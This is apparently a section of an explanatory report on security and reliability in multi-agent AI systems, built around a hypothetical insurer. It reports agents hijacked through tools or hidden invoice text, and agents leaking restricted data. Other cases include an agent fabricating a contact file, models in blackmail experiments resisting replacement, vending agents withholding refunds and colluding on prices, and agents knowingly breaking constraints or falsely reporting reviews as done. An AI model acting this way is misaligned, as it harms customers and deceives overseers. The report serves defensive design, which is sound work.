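An agent identity is a name that an agent can prove is its own, usually with a secret cryptographic key. The agencies recommend a separate key for every agent, a register of approved agents and their roles, and software that refuses any agent or key missing from the register. If the insurer's three payment agents shared one login, its records would not show which one had sent a payment. According to a Japanese report, @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* warns against employees lending agents their own passwords, because this makes it hard to establish who carried out a transaction.

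An agent's identity shows which agent made a request, but not what prompted the request. In one of the Five Eyes examples, an attacker takes over a minor tool that a procurement agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took these actions under its own name. How much damage the attacker can do depends on the agent's access.

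Least privilege is the rule that an agent gets only the access its current task needs. This is easier to apply to a fixed program, whose author knows every step it will take. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper for NIST, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how to apply the rule when nobody can fully predict at deployment what an agent will need to do. A partial answer is to decide on access one request at a time. The payment agent would start with almost no access, and a separate program would grant it what each approved claim requires. The Five Eyes agencies also recommend checking permissions at every request. They describe a customer support system that checks permissions only at start-up, so it keeps relying on old ones after an attacker takes over one of its components.

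The agencies also recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete. A one-year key stolen at a random moment remains usable for six months on average, compared with two and a half minutes for a five-minute key.

A key with narrower permissions would have prevented the PocketOS deletion, as would an expired key. But a short expiry time does little to restrain an agent while its key is still valid. The deletion took nine seconds, far less than the lifetime of a five-minute key.

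### The rule for delegation

To keep an agent from borrowing another's wider access, the effective permission has to be the intersection of three sets:

effective permission = *R* ∩ *A* ∩ *T*

*R* is what the requester may know or do, *A* is what the agent carrying out the request may know or do, and *T* is what the task needs. The symbol ∩ means that only what is in all three sets remains.

Suppose the assessment agent needs to know whether another goodwill payment would exceed a policyholder's quarterly cap. It has no login for the payment records, so it asks the payment agent.

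| Request to the payment agent | Assessment agent may know (*R*) | Payment agent may know (*A*) | Task needs (*T*) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This quarter's goodwill payments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Payments from earlier years | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| The policyholder's bank details | No | Yes | No | Refused |
| A confidential note that one payment is under dispute | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
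| The surveyor's report on the house | Yes | No | No | Refused |

*R* has to describe what the assessment agent may know, not what it can reach with its own tools. Otherwise the rule would block even the first request, and delegation would be pointless. The disputed payment shows the rule's drawback. The note affects the answer, but the assessment agent may not see it, so a person with authority over both has to decide.

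When a request passes through a chain of agents, it must be limited to the permissions shared by every person and agent in the chain. Each additional agent can then remove permissions but never add any. Suppose a policyholder asks the intake agent about a payment, the intake agent asks the assessment agent, and the assessment agent asks the payment agent. If the payment agent checks only the assessment agent's permissions, the policyholder could receive internal records. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes how to enforce this rule with signed records of who authorised whom, when and for what. The Five Eyes agencies likewise recommend that agents delegate only with an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.

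When the payment agent pays a claim, it acts for the insurer, under a standing instruction to pay claims that have a valid approval. If the rule treated it as acting for the assessment agent, which may not send money, *R* would never include a payment and the insurer could not pay anyone. The assessment agent only needs permission to submit a claim for approval. The approval check is therefore critical, because anyone who can forge an approval can trigger a payment.

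### An experiment with delegated requests

Ma and colleagues tested what happens when nothing enforces such a rule. An employee asked an assistant agent for information, and the assistant passed the request to a specialist agent with wider access. The specialist had a channel for checking what the employee was allowed to see but did not use it in any of the 90 runs. Restricted information reached the employee in 70 of them. The rate varied from one run in nine for one model to all nine for four others.

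The assistant hardly worked as a second line of defence. It received restricted information from the specialist 73 times and passed it on 70 times. The three exceptions all came from one model.

In the 30 runs about personnel records, salary data never reached the employee, but performance ratings did in 21. This suggests that the specialist withheld what seemed sensitive in general instead of checking what this employee was allowed to see. A better sense of what is sensitive would not be enough, because some ratings are open to a manager but not to a colleague.

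Ma and colleagues then changed the workflow so that the employee's verified permissions were sent with the request. In 20 new runs, the employee received no restricted information but still got a response every time.

The retest used only one model implementation. A model that leaked at the average rate before the repair would almost never produce 20 clean runs in a row by chance, but one that leaked in one run out of nine would do so about one time in ten. A company that copies the repair should therefore have software remove restricted records before the specialist sees them, so that the result depends less on the model. The company also needs an accurate list of what each employee may see, which the researchers supplied in their experiment.

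### Second signatures and human approval

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest separating duties by using different agents to coordinate, read and act. They recommend approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, and by a person as well when they are high.

Requiring approval from several agents is less well supported, because agents in the joint-task game gave each other approval. Separating agents' duties is more dependable when it limits what each agent can access. For example, an agent that can only read records cannot send money, even if another agent persuades it to try.

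The agencies recommend human approval where a mistake would do serious harm, for example before an agent deletes critical records. The people who design or operate the system should decide which acts need approval, because an agent that decides this can exempt its own acts. Software should also hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

When the insurer sets the threshold, whether an act can be undone matters at least as much as the amount involved. The insurer may be able to recover a mistaken payment of 5,000 dollars, but if an agent deletes the only photographs of a 300-dollar loss, nobody can restore them.

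### Logs that someone can use

A useful log entry includes the agent, the original requester, the permission used and the result. The agent must not be able to change the entry, so the Five Eyes agencies recommend denying agents write access to logs. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a further safeguard in which each entry contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one. If an entry is altered, it no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next entry. Fingerprints do not reveal events that were never recorded, so the logging program has to run outside the agent's control.

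The agencies also warn that agents' long, repetitive logs make it hard to find what matters. Ma and colleagues tested whether another agent could review such logs. They gave an auditor agent records of 100 runs, 44 of which contained a known failure, and it found all 44.

The auditor had to cite specific steps in the record for each finding, and in 80 of 81 findings those citations led to real steps. When the same model was simply asked for a free-text audit, 42 of 87 findings had citations that led to real steps. With Grok 4.20 Reasoning as the auditor, the full procedure found only 18 of the 44 failures. The original auditor also reported problems in 33 of the 56 runs without a known failure. Some of those problems may have been real, but a person would have to check each one.

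### Cutting an agent off

Revocation withdraws an agent's access. In further advice from July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate mentions mechanisms to interrupt or halt agents, alongside live monitoring and alerts. Revocation should also end any access the agent has passed on. Otherwise, a helper could carry on after the insurer has stopped the payment agent.

How quickly a revocation takes effect depends on where systems check permissions. The Cloud Security Alliance describes signed grants that a system can verify without consulting a central register. Such a system might keep accepting a revoked grant until it expires. If the grant lasts five minutes and a payment agent sends one payment per second, up to 300 more payments could go out after the revocation.

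The Five Eyes agencies instead recommend checking every request with a central service. This makes revocation almost immediate, but a failure of that service could stop all the agents at once. For payments, a short interruption is probably better than letting 300 go out after the insurer has tried to stop them.

### NIST's newer work

NIST's concept paper drew more than 600 responses, and in October 2026 NIST followed it with ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. The principles also call for people to be involved when the stakes rise, and for an agent's permissions to be kept separate from its decisions, so that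 a hidden instruction that changes its plan does not change what it is allowed to do.

These principles largely agree with the Five Eyes advice. NIST says current standards and technology do not fully meet all of them, so for now they are design goals. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide. The concept paper had also left agents from untrusted outside sources for later work. The insurer can give an identity to each of its own agents, but not to one that a repair shop sends to negotiate an invoice.

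Also in October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents. US federal agencies now call AI "super intelligence", following an executive order of September 2026. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that deploy them. They cover "control incidents", in which an agent, without being instructed to, takes significant actions that compromise its operator's policies or safeguards.

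National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that this definition excludes actions caused by an outsider's hidden instructions. If text in an invoice steered the payment agent, that would not count as a control incident, although the insurer would need to stop the agent just as quickly. The practices also call for controls designed on the assumption that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses and configuration mistakes. On that assumption, a forgotten key with broad access is a serious danger even if no outsider knows about it.

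### Harm within permission

Even under least privilege, the payment agent can pay a false claim, because paying valid ones requires the same access. In Ma and colleagues' compensation workflow, permitted payments likewise added up to more than the shared cap.

Some apparent cases are really failures of least privilege. In a Five Eyes example, a malicious employee asks an agent to install a security update and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent's permissions allow both, but installing updates does not require permission to delete logs. Narrower access would prevent the deletion, though it would not help with the false claim.

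Limits can still cap the loss when they cannot prevent the act:

maximum loss = largest payment × payments per hour × hours until someone stops the agent

If the payment agent can send 2,000 dollars at a time and 30 payments an hour, and the insurer compares payments with invoices once a day, the insurer could lose 1.44 million dollars before anyone notices. An hourly comparison that immediately stops the agent would reduce this to 60,000 dollars. A daily limit of 100,000 dollars on all payments would cap each day's loss even if the comparison missed the false claims. These figures hold only if software outside the agent enforces the limits. The insurer also has to set the limits high enough to pay valid claims after a storm, which restricts how far it can reduce the maximum loss.

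### Too many approvals, too little time

People who receive many approval requests may stop reading them. @IT reports that NIST compares this with login fatigue, where people receive so many security prompts that they approve one without thinking. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer who approves everything is right 999 times. The record then shows that a human approved the harmful act, although nobody checked it. NIST's comparison is plausible, but it is an analogy, not a measurement of how people supervise agents.

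One remedy is to ask people for approval less often. NIST describes "flight plans", in which a person approves a range of actions in advance and software keeps the agent within it. The insurer could approve a plan to pay 80 listed storm claims, up to 60,000 dollars in total, only to bank accounts already on file. One approval would replace 80, but a mistake in the plan could affect all 80 payments. The insurer could also test its reviewers by planting false requests.

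Even attentive reviewers can fall behind when agents work quickly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can outpace human monitoring, and one of the failures Reid and colleagues examine is oversight becoming saturated before people can intervene. If the insurer's agents send 90 requests an hour and a reviewer can properly check 60, 240 requests will be waiting after eight hours, and adding more agents will only lengthen the queue.

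Software can make an agent wait before it does anything irreversible, and if nobody has reviewed the request, it should be refused. Railway's delay on deletions is similar. But waiting can do harm, for example when a family needs a hotel room after a fire. In that case, it would be better to allow a small emergency payment without prior approval, with a limit on the total and a review the next day.

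### When dismissal is no deterrent

An agent has no career or freedom to lose, and the 2025 blackmail experiments suggest that threatening to replace it may even be counterproductive. Those scenarios were contrived, but they give no reason to rely on the threat of revocation. Penalties within a task are also unreliable, since most pairs in Cahyono's experiment kept accepting unchecked work despite them.

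Most of these measures work even if the agent does not fear punishment. An agent cannot delete files with a key that lacks permission to do so, and a revoked key stops working. Deterrence still matters for the people who use agents or are responsible for them. Booth and colleagues propose linking agents to specific users, so that a manager who has an agent alter a claim file would leave his own name in the log. An employee who has to answer for an agent's permissions also has a reason to keep them narrow.

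## Hallucination that spreads from agent to agent

Limits on what agents may do cannot stop them from relying on each other's false statements. If the insurer's intake agent records a 4,000-dollar repair quote that no plumber gave, the payment agent may send the money because of that entry.

### Four ways to get a figure wrong

The invented quote is a hallucination, since no source supports it. Three other faults could leave the same wrong figure in the claim file.

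| Fault | What the plumber's quote says | What the intake agent writes | What to fix first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | There is no quote | $4,000 | The agent's habit of filling gaps |
| Lie | $2,000 | $4,000, although its own notes say $2,000 | The agent's goals or incentives |
| Inherited error | $4,000, a typing error for $400 | $4,000 | The source |
| Loss of meaning in a handoff | $4,000 if the wall has to come down | $4,000 | The summary or the form |

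An agent lies when it tries to make others believe something it takes to be false. An investigator can look for signs of lying by comparing the statement with the agent's notes, or by repeating the task with a different incentive, since an ordinary hallucination should not depend on who gains from it.

An inherited error is also false, but a better model would copy it just as accurately. Lost meaning can lead to a hallucination later, as when the next agent explains the figure by writing that the plumber found the wall beyond repair.

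### Why models hallucinate

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) traces hallucination to two stages of a model's development. In the first, the model learns to predict text. With enough examples it learns spelling, which follows patterns. However, if a person's birthday appears in the training text once or never, the model can produce a plausible date but cannot work out the right one, because birthdays follow no pattern.

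Later training and testing could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. They typically give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10 percent chance of guessing the date correctly would average 0.1 points by guessing and none by admitting ignorance. Developers who choose models by these scores therefore favour models that guess.

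A workflow can create the same pressure. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a chatbot asks a booking agent for flights to Sydney without naming a departure airport. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city.

Giving a model documents to consult reduces its need to guess. Hu and colleagues argue that this is not enough in a multi-agent system, because a false statement can gain credibility each time another agent accepts it.

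### From a guess to a record

At the insurer, a guess could become an established fact in four steps:

1. The intake agent sees a stain in a photograph and writes that a pipe "probably burst around 3 March".
2. The assessment agent summarises this as "pipe burst on 3 March".
3. The claims database has a field for the date of loss but none for doubt, so it stores 3 March.
4. The approval agent cites the database, and the payment agent cites the approval.

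Anyone who checks the file later will find several documents that agree. If the policy began on 2 March, the insurer may have paid for damage that happened before it provided cover. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes the same process, in which other agents treat a claim as supporting evidence and repeat it, which makes it seem more credible.

Ma and colleagues found this pattern in records of other researchers' systems. In one programming task, an agent reported that it could not yet run a test because a software library was missing, and included the output it expected. The planning agent mistook the expected output for a real result and declared the repair verified.

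A longer case comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. Reid and colleagues recount that in mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file, named as an export of the 93-person mailing list, instead of reporting that there was no list. Agents that found the file treated it as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find, and each agent lost more than eight hours of working time.

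The error spread through the file without any further message, so an operator who had read only the chat could have missed how the agents came to treat the made-up claim as fact.

### Ten steps and three votes

Small error rates add up in a chain. Suppose ten agents work on a claim in turn, each has a 2 percent chance of introducing an error, and the errors are independent and never corrected. The chance of at least one error is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18.3 percent.

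Corrections lower this figure considerably. If every agent after the first catches half of the errors that reach it, about 3.9 percent of claims leave the tenth step with an error, and if each catches a tenth, about 12.1 percent do. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Barrak of a chain with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. A flawed plan at the start was the best predictor of failure. The calculation without corrections is a better guide for a chain like that.

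Agents can also work side by side and vote. Suppose three agents each err 10 percent of the time, and always give the same wrong answer when they do. If their errors are independent, the chance of a wrong majority is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028,

or 2.8 percent. If all three rely on one source and err only when it is wrong, they are wrong together 10 percent of the time. The second and third agents then add nothing.

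This is false corroboration, in which agents appear to agree but all rely on the same source. It is most misleading when the vote is unanimous. If the agents' errors are independent, a unanimous answer is wrong about once in 730 cases. If they share a single source, it is wrong once in ten, but the approval agent sees three confirmations either way. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the purchasing, product and finance departments each approve a proposal using the same dashboard, so the file appears to show three independent reviews. They define this risk but do not test it.

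Agents can also share errors because their models resemble each other. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 models in which two models that both answered wrongly chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. With three equally tempting wrong answers, they would match by chance one time in three. The finding does not establish how often models make mistakes on the same question, but it means that two matching answers are weaker evidence of correctness than they seem.

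### An approval that nobody gave

In one of the workflows that Ma and colleagues simulated, an uncertain statement passes through a company. A finance manager says in a meeting that he personally leans towards giving a customer an 18 percent discount. Only the pricing committee can approve it, and nobody has asked the committee.

Six agents handle the matter over two rounds. The first reads the meeting transcript and writes a summary. Others update the customer database and the sales forecast and draft an email. A sales agent decides whether to send the email, and a finance agent can put the request to the committee. Every agent except the first sees only what other agents have written. The database has four values for a decision's status, and none of them means that one manager likes the idea.

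Ma and colleagues ran ten models through five versions of this workflow, three times each. In 38 of the 150 runs, the final email misstated whether the company had approved the discount or whether anyone had submitted it for approval.

Of the 146 first summaries that Ma and colleagues could assess, 137 left out that the manager was only expressing an inclination. By contrast, the terms of the discount contained errors in at most 3.3 percent of documents at any stage, so someone who checked only the figures would have found little wrong.

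The false approval tended to enter later. The customer database was the most common place for the decision's status to first go wrong, in 41 runs. In 50 runs, an agent had to combine the database and the summary when the two disagreed. It chose the version that committed the company further in 41 of those runs and the more cautious one in the other nine, and it never reported the contradiction.

Wrong information appeared during a handoff in 96 runs, and other steps in the workflow stopped it before it reached the customer in 60 of them. In 35 of those 60, the sales agent stopped it when deciding whether to send the email. The workflow did not stop it in the other 36 runs, so at least two of the 38 wrong emails must have come from runs outside the 96.

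An email that announces an approval is a hallucination by the definition used here, because nothing in the meeting supports it. One agent left out a qualification, another picked the nearest value on a form, and a third chose the more definite of two versions, so no single agent had to invent the whole story.

### A review without the evidence

Agents can also create false confidence by sending work to the wrong reviewer. In another of Ma and colleagues' workflows, a coordinating agent had to choose a legal, commercial or general reviewer for a software contract worth $180,000 a year. Each reviewer described its own abilities. Only the legal reviewer could read the company policies that revealed the contract's most important defect, a clause allowing suppliers to process data in any country.

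In 149 of 240 runs, the coordinator did not send the contract to the legal reviewer. The legal reviewer caught the clause in 84.1 percent of the contracts it received, while the general reviewer, which received most of the work, caught it in 35.4 percent. The approval agent then saw a short summary with no field for the reviewer's identity, and it learned who had reviewed the contract in only nine runs. In one run, the general reviewer recommended signing without doing a real review, and the next agent described the contract as reviewed, with no open risk.

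The whole chain of failures was rare. In six runs, the review missed the clause, the summary lost every sign of risk and the approval agent let the contract through. Time pressure explains much of the poor routing. The coordinator passed over the legal reviewer in 23 of 30 runs under time pressure, but in 6 of 30 with a relaxed deadline. A list of verified abilities lowered the number from 23 to 16.

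### How the arrangement of agents changes errors

These workflows have fixed structures, so their results cannot show whether another arrangement would have done better. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, giving single agents and teams the same tools and roughly the same computing budget. The table shows three of the tasks. The first row gives a single agent's average success rate, and the other rows show how much higher or lower a team's rate was relative to it.

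| Arrangement | Financial analysis | Web research | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 34.9% | 31.8% | 56.8% |
| Separate agents, results joined without checking | +57% | −35% | −70.0% |
| A coordinator directs the others | +80.8% | +0.2% | −50.3% |
| Agents debate as equals | +74.5% | +9.2% | −41.5% |

In financial analysis, a coordinator reduced the share of failed tasks from 65.1 to 36.9 percent. Agents could examine regulatory filings, news and other material at the same time, then combine what they found. The planning tasks, set in the game Minecraft, had steps that had to happen in order. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item. A team split this work unnecessarily and used its budget on messages.

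Kim and colleagues report that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times and coordinated agents 4.4 times. These factors are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on the amount of text in the records. Measured by failed tasks, the amplification was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times. A program joined the separate agents' answers without a vote, so their poor results are not evidence against majority voting.

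Kim and colleagues also report that adding agents tends to worsen results once a single agent solves over 45 percent of tasks. One exception was everyday office tasks, where a single agent succeeded 62.9 percent of the time and debating teams did slightly better, at 66.4 percent.

*From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread of an error much as an epidemiologist would model an infection. In the early stage, the number of affected agents is multiplied each round by about

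1 − *δ* + *βρ*

where *β* is the chance that an error passes along a connection, *δ* is the chance that an affected agent drops it, and *ρ* measures how densely the agents are connected (it is the largest eigenvalue of the table of connections). The error spreads if *βρ* is greater than *δ*. For five agents that all message each other, *ρ* is 4. For four agents connected only through a fifth, it is 2. If *β* is 0.1 and *δ* is 0.3, the error grows by 10 percent a round in the fully connected group and shrinks by 10 percent a round in the group with a hub.

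The experiments gave the opposite order. Errors quickly reached nearly all agents in systems with a hub and built up more slowly in decentralised ones. Under this model, agents must have adopted errors more readily, or dropped them less often, when messages came through the hub. This seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' finding that a coordinator contains errors. The two studies measure different things, but it probably also matters whether the coordinator checks results, which can stop an error, or only relays them, which spreads it to everyone.

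*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) identifies 14 failure modes in three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. The list came from 150 records annotated by experts, who agreed closely on the labels (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), according to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026). A language model then labelled a larger set, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) puts at 1,642 records from seven frameworks. Reid and colleagues report that about a third of the failures were miscoordination between agents.

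*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues' conclusion that better models would not be enough. Ma and colleagues' results with newer models partly support this. Wrong emails in the discount workflow ranged from one in 15 runs for Grok 4.3 to nine in 15 for DeepSeek V3.2, so choosing a better model would help a good deal but would not remove the problem. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), which reviews an earlier version of Cemri and colleagues' study, reports that clearer roles and improved coordination were also insufficient on their own.

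### When debate and cross-checking help

Agents can give more accurate answers when they criticise each other's work. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du and colleagues had several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. Accuracy rose from 77 to 85 percent on school mathematics problems and from 66 to 74 percent on facts in short biographies. Kim and colleagues note that teams of five agents have also reached 89 percent on a standard test of short programming problems.

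On such tasks, every agent sees the full question, and one agent's mistake does not change what the others see. An agent can often recognise another's better solution by working through the steps. In a long task, however, the first agent's mistake may alter the files or plan that the others rely on, and a later vote cannot restore what was lost.

Part of the gain from debate may come from trying more than once. Kim and colleagues cite Smit and colleagues, who found that debate does not reliably beat self-consistency, where one model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is used. A company should compare the two methods before paying for debate.

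Voting also needs agents that are usually right. If each of three independent agents errs 60 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, the majority is wrong 64.8 percent of the time, so voting is less accurate than asking one agent.

Debate can lead agents to abandon a correct answer. In one forecasting case in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a minority did so because other agents criticised their view. In another, a chain of agents arrived at a confident probability because later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. These are single cases, but they fit the wider research that Reid and colleagues review, in which models tend to move towards the majority whether or not it is right.

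The insurer would therefore gain most from a debate in which each agent writes its answer before seeing the others', and at least one agent has evidence that the rest lack. If three agents all argue from the same summary of a police report, they cannot discover that the report itself is missing.

### Recording where a claim came from

Provenance is the record of where a statement came from and who changed it. In the AI Village, a label saying that Sonnet had created the contact file without a source would have distinguished it from a file that Sonnet had found. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) describes how to trace claims by breaking each answer into single statements and tracking them from one agent to the next.

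A more detailed record takes more work to keep and use. A claim file with 200 statements that passes through five handoffs needs 1,000 entries, and the record is useful only if agents or people read the relevant ones.

A provenance record can also be false. In one of Ma and colleagues' runs, an employee's assistant asked a personnel agent about a colleague and got back only a follow-up question and a fragment of code. The assistant then told the employee that the personnel agent had confirmed the colleague's move to another team. If agents write their own source labels, the assistant would label this statement "personnel department". Software should instead link each statement to the message or document it came from, although that source may also be wrong.

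### Separating "proposed" from "approved"

An obvious fix for the discount workflow is to give the database separate fields for a proposal and an approval. Ma and colleagues tried something close to this by adding four fields, including details of the approver. The table compares this version with others, each of which they ran 30 times.

| Version | Wrong emails | Correct emails | No email sent |
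|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Added fields | 12 | 13 | 5 |
| No time pressure | 5 | 8 | 17 |
| The less committal version wins | 5 | 16 | 9 |

The added fields did not help. Wrong emails rose slightly, though with 30 runs the increase may be due to chance. Agents also contacted the real approver less often than in any other version. Ma and colleagues suggest that a completed approval field may look like evidence that somebody did the review.

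Separate fields are still useful if an agent cannot fill in "approved" itself. The insurer's software could set that value only when it receives a signature from the approval agent or a person. The software would need a connection to every system where people give approvals, and an approval by telephone would not count until someone entered it.

Telling agents to keep the less committal version when two records disagreed took fewer resources and produced the most correct emails, though it could also hold back a genuine approval that had reached only one record. Removing time pressure reduced wrong emails by the same amount, but partly because agents sent fewer emails overall.

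Neither measure solves the problem of outdated copies. After Ma and colleagues strengthened the check before sending, 3 of 20 new emails were still wrong. In some of these runs, an outdated summary replaced a later, genuine approval. The company needs one current record of the decision that every other document must match. Separate fields also do not protect against an approver who signs because of a false report.

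### Checking the original documents

Checking a claim against the original source can catch both inventions and lost qualifications. How much a check helps depends on how accurate it is and where in the chain it happens. In the ten-step chain, nine checks between the steps, each catching half of the errors, left 3.9 percent of claims wrong. A single check at the end would leave about 9 percent wrong if it caught half of the errors, but 1.8 percent if it caught nine in ten. A careful comparison with the invoices before payment may therefore catch more errors than a quick look at every handoff. However, a check at the end is too late if an earlier agent has already done something irreversible.

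Ma and colleagues repaired the contract workflow with a check of this kind. Before anyone could sign, the software required evidence of a legal review that covered the current contract and every important topic. In all 20 new runs, the approval agent referred the contract to someone else instead of signing. These contracts were all defective, so the result does not show how often the check would delay a sound one.

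Such a check takes the reviewer's time and requires access to the originals, which may contain private information that the reviewer should not see. It also misses errors inherited from the originals, because a file copied from a forged or mistyped invoice will still match it.

### Finding independent sources

An independent source can reveal an error in the original. The insurer might ask a surveyor to inspect the damage, or compare a plumber's quote with prices for similar work. These checks cost money and delay honest claims, so they make most sense for large or unusual claims.

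*The Six Sigma Agent* proposes redundant agents and consensus as a general remedy for unreliable systems. A majority vote of three agents can reduce the error rate from 10 to 2.8 percent, but only if their errors are independent. Using models from different companies helps only with errors that come from the models. The AI Village had such a mixture, and its agents still shared a belief in the contact list because they shared the file. Similarly, if an insurer buys three models and gives each the same claim summary, all three rely on a single source.

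### Permission to say "I don't know"

All these checks would have fewer errors to catch if agents said when they were unsure. Kalai and colleagues propose changing test scoring that rewards guessing. The test instructions would state a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer would score one point, "I don't know" would score zero, and a wrong answer would lose *t* / (1 − *t*) points. At a threshold of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. An answer with probability *p* of being right then scores *p* − 9(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only if *p* is above 0.9.

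An insurer that rents its agents cannot retrain them this way, but it can allow "unknown" as an answer on every form and send any claim with that answer to a person. In the booking example from Reid and colleagues, the agent stops and asks when the form's departure airport field is empty.

Abstaining can create considerable work for people. If each agent in the ten-step chain abstained in exactly the 2 percent of cases where it would otherwise err, no claim would be wrong, but a person would have to deal with 18.3 percent of them. Real agents will also abstain in some cases they would have got right and answer confidently in others they get wrong.

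Permission to report a contradiction may not be enough either. Nothing in the discount workflow prevented the agents from reporting that two records disagreed, yet they never did so in the 50 runs where the records conflicted. The insurer's software should therefore compare the records itself and hold the payment whenever they disagree.

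## Unethical behaviour in groups of agents

Agents can also treat people badly even when every record is accurate. The insurer's agents may read each invoice correctly and still keep a family waiting months for its money. Laws, stated policies and widely held moral norms come from different people, so anyone who calls an agent's conduct unethical should say which kind of rule it broke.

### Law, policy and contested norms

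| Standard | Who may set it | Example at the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legislatures, regulators and courts | California generally gives an insurer 40 days after proof of a claim to accept or deny it |
| Policy | The insurer's management, within the law | The handbook promises a decision within 30 days |
| Widely held moral norm | No single body; it rests on broad agreement | An insurer should not exploit a customer's urgent need for money |
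| Contested moral norm | Management, openly and after hearing those affected | Whether families in hardship should jump the queue |

Reasonable people disagree about whether hardship should affect the order of the queue, so an agent that ignores it does not meet the definition of unethical behaviour unless the law or the insurer's policy settles the question. The agent should not settle it alone, because its choice would affect thousands of customers who would not know there was anything to contest.

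The model's vendor also sets a standard. Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) scored groups of agents against it in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. They write that they do not measure whether conduct is ethical in any broader sense. Although a vendor can decide what its model will refuse to do, it has no authority to decide what an insurer owes its customers.

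### A delay that no agent chose

Suppose the insurer tells its intake, assessment and approval agents to finish their work within seven days of receiving the last document. Each agent may ask a policyholder for one more document if that would make the decision safer. A policyholder reports a stolen laptop and sends everything needed to prove the loss.

1. The intake agent asks for the original receipt. The policyholder takes eight days to find it, and the agent finishes seven days later.
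2. The assessment agent asks for a photograph of the broken lock. Another 15 days pass.
3. The approval agent asks for a clearer copy of the police report, which takes 15 days more.

The decision comes after 3 × (8 + 7) = 45 days, although every agent met its target. If the policyholder had replied in four days each time, the decision would have taken 33 days, which meets the Californian deadline but breaks the handbook's promise. Replies in two days would have reduced the total to 27, which meets both.

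The 45-day case meets the definition even though no agent lied, hid anything or tried to delay the claim. The deadline applies to the insurer's conduct, whatever its agents' motives. A late payment after a hurricane would also meet the definition, but how much blame the insurer deserves depends on what it knew and could have changed. Managers who see the 45-day total and keep the target anyway are choosing to allow the delay.

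Whether the 27-day case is unethical depends on the moral norm. If managers learn that customers who need money quickly give up after the second request, and keep the requests for that reason, most people would call this exploitation even though the insurer met every deadline.

### Pressure from targets

The laptop claim shows how a target can cause harm without any agent noticing, but agents may also notice the harm and go ahead. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard, working with Andon Labs, studied agents that ran vending machine businesses. According to the Harvard Gazette (2026), nobody told the agents whether or not to cut legal or ethical corners. Some withheld a customer's refund or colluded on prices. Soltes calls this misconduct deliberate and attributes it to the agents' pursuit of profit.

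An experiment can show that the target itself causes such conduct only if it varies the target and keeps everything else the same. Ma and colleagues came close to this with the service agents that checked less under pressure, and in their outage workflow the reviewers investigated least when conditions encouraged the fastest resolution. But these results show carelessness, which is easier to produce than deliberate wrongdoing. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of deliberate wrongdoing, ODCV-Bench, in which some agents recognised that they were violating a constraint and continued in order to achieve the result.

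Targets also make it easier for people to be dishonest. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis et al., *Nature*, 2025), participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers. About 95 percent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but only 12 to 16 percent chose full honesty when they could give a machine a general goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. A vague goal let them profit from a lie without asking for one. In the same way, a manager who would never write "delay valid claims" might set a target for lower payouts and not ask how the agents meet it.

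Köbis and colleagues also found that language models were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions when both received the same ones. These experiments involved a person and a single machine, so they show how dishonesty can enter a group of agents from outside, but not how it spreads among them.

### Imitation of other agents

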